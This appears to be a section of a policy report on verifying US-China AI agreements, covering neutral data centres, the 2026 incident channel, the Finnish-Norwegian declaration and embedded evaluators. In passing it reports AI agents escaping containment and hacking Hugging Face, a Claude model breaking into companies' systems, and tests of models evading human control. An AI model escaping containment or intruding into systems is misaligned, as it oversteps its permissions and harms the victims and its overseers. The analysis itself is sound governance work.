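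The next large AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland wants it to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The announced priorities are prosperity and the responsible use of AI, with no mention of verification. The government has budgeted about 6 million francs and, to save money, will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, as Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported. Officials could still discuss a shared workshop or data centre there, but the summit's plans don't suggest that Switzerland is offering to host one.

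### Singapore and the Gulf

Singapore could serve as "convenor and testbed" for ways of making AI agreements verifiable, according to *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, an opinion article in The Business Times. The proposal comes from commentators, not the government. A testbed is a more modest role than a permanent host, because engineers could test the equipment on public models without putting secrets at risk.

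Singapore has strong ties to both China and the United States. China is its largest trading partner, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large data centres in Singapore, and American warships use its naval base at Changi. Like Switzerland, it imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022. Beijing might accept Singapore as a host for joint experiments but still refuse to send an unreleased model there because of the American navy's access to Changi.

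The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of money, and they are keen to host data centres. Saudi Arabia has published a draft law to create "data embassies", data centres with a sovereign status similar to that of a diplomatic mission. Tayara says in *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* that both foreign states and technology companies could use them. Such a law could settle in advance which country's courts and police had authority inside a neutral centre. The drafters would have to adapt the idea, because an embassy normally belongs to one state and a neutral centre would have to be accountable to two.

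A law also cannot protect a building from another country's weapons. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

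The Amazon sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently. A centre that only checked claims would lose no irreplaceable data, because provers keep their originals. The greater danger would come in the hours after an attack, with the guards evacuated, firefighters inside and the sensors without power. Each side would then probably use its right to wipe the machines, if the controls still worked.

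The strikes also showed that sites in the same region can fail together, which weakens the earlier calculation about several sites. Amazon had divided its UAE operation among three groups of data centres so that it could survive the loss of one, but the attack disabled two. Reserve centres would therefore have to be in countries that the same war was unlikely to reach.

Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike suggests it might have spared a centre with Chinese guards and no American military work. But China would have other reasons to distrust a Gulf host. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so both countries' plans depend on American companies and export permits.

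### Two sites instead of one neutral host

None of these countries looks fully neutral to both the United States and China. Switzerland has the best case because it belongs to no military alliance and has long experience of hosting negotiations, but it depends on American technology and can join sanctions against China. The host's sympathies would matter less if joint physical control worked well, because the host could not get into the machines whichever side it favoured. They would matter most in a war or a serious quarrel, when joint control would be most likely to break down.

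The rivals could instead do without a third country and build two matching centres, one in the United States and one in China, with guards and engineers from both countries at each. They would then have to decide which centre should check whose claims:

| Where the check takes place | Main risk to the prover | Main risk to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| On the prover's soil | The verifier's staff may spy nearby | The prover may rig the result or steal the secret tests |
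| On the verifier's soil | The verifier may steal the model | The prover's staff may spy nearby |

Harack and colleagues note that states may trust hardware on their own territory far more than hardware elsewhere, so a government would probably prefer to have its models checked at home. If that government seized the centre, it would capture mostly its own data, and the verifier would know at once that something was wrong. It would be much more tempted to seize a centre that held the other side's models.

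The verifier's main worry would be that the machines might confirm a false claim. The verifier's own guards and sensors could watch the machines, and engineers could run the same public model at both centres and compare the results. But a rigged machine might give correct results for a public model and false ones for a secret model, as the designers of the warhead instruments feared.

Each government would also have some of the other's staff on its territory. If China expelled the American guards, the United States could expel the Chinese ones, as countries do with diplomats. This should discourage minor harassment, but a serious quarrel could close both centres within days, whereas a centre in a third country might stay open. Chips on a state's own soil would also be useless as a pledge, because the state would keep them if it left the agreement.

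The best location depends partly on which secrets are at stake. If a government wanted to show that a military model met published rules, the verifier would have few secrets to lose, so the check could take place in that government's own country. If CAISI brought its hidden PortBench questions to test an unreleased Chinese model, both sides would have secrets to lose and would more easily accept a third country.

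## What governments and companies had accepted by the end of 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not publicly agreed on any way of checking each other's AI claims, so they were a long way from choosing a site for a neutral data centre. Leaders and ministers from 20 other countries had asked the UN's members to consider an institution that could help verify claims, and some AI companies had backed closer examination by outsiders.

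### A line for reporting incidents

The talks grew out of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Beijing in May. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the rivalry over chips, talent and military uses exposed any such talks to doubts about intent, access and verification.

Officials had concrete incidents to discuss the same month, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a misconfigured test had left its model Claude connected to the internet, and that Claude had broken into three companies' systems, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

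On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng. They agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent said the two sides would then discuss protocols to agree on which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

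Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington a few days later. The two governments promised to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a session in November. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

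Nothing made public obliges either government to report any particular event. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November the two sides had not said how serious an incident must be to require an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. By contrast, the American and Russian officers in Colorado in 1999 had a list of seven facts to exchange about each missile launch.

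In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would tell each side how the other tests its models, but it would not let either side check that the tests had been done.

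Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, with no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent announced a further understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

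The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the officials' own dialogue was due on 27 November. It remains unclear whether the dialogue took place, and with what result.

### What an unchecked warning is worth

Suppose that agents running in a Chinese data centre break into an American power company, and Beijing uses the new channel to say that a developer lost control of them. A government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same message. If Washington thinks a guilty government and an innocent one are equally likely to send it, the message should not change its view of whether Beijing ordered the attack. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and faster communication doesn't solve it.

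Some warnings are useful whatever the sender's motives, because the recipient can check them alone. If Beijing says which software flaw the agents used, the power company can look in its own logs and fix it. An admission is also easier to believe than a denial, because the government making it exposes one of its own companies to blame.

A government's silence is the hardest thing to interpret, because it may mean that nothing happened, that the government is hiding something, or that it doesn't know. A government may not know about an incident because its companies haven't reported it. For example, OpenAI confirmed in September that software built on its models had targeted another website before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

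*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, would go further than the agreed channel. It recommends a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, as well as consultation and review after an incident. Verification could become part of such a review, because the injured side would want to see the agents' instructions and logs.

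A neutral data centre could examine those records without releasing them if trustworthy equipment had recorded cryptographic commitments to them before the incident. It could confirm, for example, that the developer had told the agents to pass a test rather than to attack a power company. But an attacker would probably have given the real orders on an unmonitored machine.

### The declaration of 21 September

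Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a broader proposal the day after Bessent met He. Their text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
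- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution", one "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. They "call for" action, mostly by others, and at most ask states to explore an idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration isn't binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify where the thresholds would lie.

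"Enable verification" could also mean several things. An institution might send its own inspectors into data centres, approve laboratories to do the checking, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does, or only publish methods for governments to use on one another. These roles would need very different budgets and powers, and the first would require states to give up some control over their own territory.

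The Finnish president's office lists 22 signatories to the call, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of countries at 21. The countries include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the text appeared. The call remains open for endorsement, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has welcomed it.

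Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the recognised nuclear powers mostly choose which facilities to open. That suits a treaty meant to stop weapons spreading, but it is a weakness in a model for AI, because the claims that most need checking come from the two leading powers, and neither has signed.

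The signatories would still have some leverage if they created their own body. Several of them host large data centres run by foreign companies, and a host country can set conditions for operating there. The Emirates could in principle require inspections of the American-backed centres planned there. The United States could respond by withholding the chips, so a host would have to value inspections much more than the data centre.

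The American government rejects this approach. Trump told the UN that week that the United States would refuse any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepted that the technology was moving fast but did not see that as a reason to restrict it through new global governance structures. According to the same article, the countries pressing hardest for controls mostly use AI made elsewhere. They would therefore lose less if its development slowed.

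China's stated position leaves more room for international verification. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's support for the UN's role does not commit it to accepting UN inspectors. Like the United States, it could also veto a Security Council measure it disliked.

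### Evaluators inside the companies

Shortly before the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. According to CNA, the evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety practices and report incidents of AI misbehaviour.

On 9 November, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a more general appeal, organised by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Seven companies signed it, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers undertook to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. What the directory contains will depend on who decides which results are sensitive.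 The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. The leaders of Britain and Japan, which were not on the September list, took part in the meeting.

An outside laboratory examines the model it receives, but someone with employee-like access could also read incident reports, learn about models the company uses only internally, and see how many attempts a test result took. That person would also be well placed to notice what the company had left out of its records, which checks at a neutral data centre can't reveal.

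A foreign government would ask who chose the evaluators. Britain could rely on the inspectors in Banbury, although Huawei paid them, because they were British and GCHQ oversaw their work. Beijing would have less reason to trust evaluators inside Anthropic, because the company or the American government would have picked them, American courts could enforce their duty of confidentiality, and they would owe China nothing. Washington would have the same doubts about evaluators whom DeepSeek chose in Hangzhou.

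Chinese officials could still learn something from embedded evaluators. Kydd's argument about biased mediators suggests that others should believe the evaluators if they report a serious failure, because their hosts would rather keep it quiet. A report that all was well would be much less credible, so embedded evaluators could warn other countries more effectively than they could reassure them.

The obvious remedy, adding evaluators from the rival country, would raise the cost of inspection (*s* in the earlier game) to a level that neither government is likely to accept. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access would see how the company trains its models and might get close to the weights. Trump ruled out anything of the kind in September, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

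### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump said the United States led in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not be "putting on brakes". China has no reason to take his word for the size of that lead. The American government's own testers put one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, only about four months behind. The two figures may measure different things, since Trump did not define his and the testers compared particular models. But a president who believes the lead is long will see little to gain from joint restraint, and might see more if he thought it was short. A shared measurement would therefore matter within the American government as well as between the two countries.

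Bessent sees AI as a contest with China, but he also has some concern about accidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported his view that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says hackers are using in cyberattacks, is for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also holds American companies responsible for what their agents do, and blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face. He said the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted, but did not propose that governments agree on a limit.

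American opponents of a limit can argue that China might sign it and then cheat undetected. The objection is stronger for undeclared data centres than for declared ones. China could raise the same objection, because it could not see inside a secret American facility either.

Chinese officials speak of developing AI and governing it together. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he did not propose slower development or inspections.

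Beijing has reason to be wary of slowing down. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump had already said of the American lead that "we're going to keep it that way". A pause under those limits would hold China in second place, and inspectors enforcing it would look like part of the same policy. Coe and Vaynman worry about what an inspecting state might do with its access, and that concern would extend to the chip controls, since American officials could learn from a list of China's chips which controls had failed.

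### Turning a promise into something to check

Some Chinese and Western researchers agree on more than their governments do. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University had already asked scientists in China and the United States to work together on checks that protect model weights. On 24 November, twelve researchers, including Chinese, American and British scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the non-profit Safe AI Forum. They argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

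The paper examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by these names, inspectors and embedded evaluators would count as oversight, cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and network taps and neutral data centres as infrastructure.

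The promises of 2026 show how much work the first step would take. The more precise versions in this table are illustrations that neither government has proposed.

| Promise | A version someone could check | Who could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the other side of serious incidents | Report within 24 hours when a company's agents enter a foreign network without permission | The victim, using its own logs | Nobody notices the intrusion |
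| Test advanced models before release | Run agreed tests on the exact weights that go on sale, and commit to the results beforehand | Examiners at a neutral data centre | The tests miss a hidden ability, or the company never releases the model |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | A named officer approves each attack that an AI system recommends | In practice, only the country's own forces | The officer approves everything |

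The military promise is the hardest to check. The two governments would first have to define which operations count as "major" and what an officer must do to be "involved". An officer who approves 60 recommendations an hour has one minute for each and may do little more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. Even a clear rule would be hard to verify, because the evidence would be in some of a state's most secret records.

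Testing before release is more promising. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed it as the next subject for the two governments, asking what developers must do before they put a system on the market. Bessent's plans for the dialogue already include it. Whether a company ran the agreed tests on a model's weights is also a question about a past event, with a definite answer.

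Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. They write that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. That work could begin before either government accepted a limit, just as engineers can test an instrument for inspecting warheads on non-secret samples.

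### Agreements that need little trust

Several groups think the two countries should start with agreements that would still work despite some dishonesty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends sharing limited information about emerging threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous AI abilities. It is especially interested in tests of whether a model could discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Officials would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and researchers outside government would handle the rest.

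Such exchanges don't need much verification because neither side gains by cheating. In the earlier game, a state did better by racing, whatever its rival did. But a government that fears losing control of its own models wants a good test for that danger even if its rival never runs one. The United States would also gain if China adopted an American test, since agents that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could attack American computers.

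Sharing tests still carries risks. CAISI's hidden questions would lose much of their value once Chinese developers had them, and describing exactly how a model might help make a pathogen could also help someone make one. The two sides would probably exchange methods and keep the most sensitive questions secret. Carnegie adds that research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States, so the Americans might at first give more than they received.

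A limit on development would be different because a country could gain an advantage by breaking it. Amodo, the hardware firm testing re-execution, argues that verification tools would let the two countries pace AI development "without having to naively trust one another". It also reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Wagman's argument for imperfect checks that make cheating costly supports the same approach. Both arguments depend on tools that nobody has yet tested against a hostile government, and on the two governments being willing to let each other's engineers test them.
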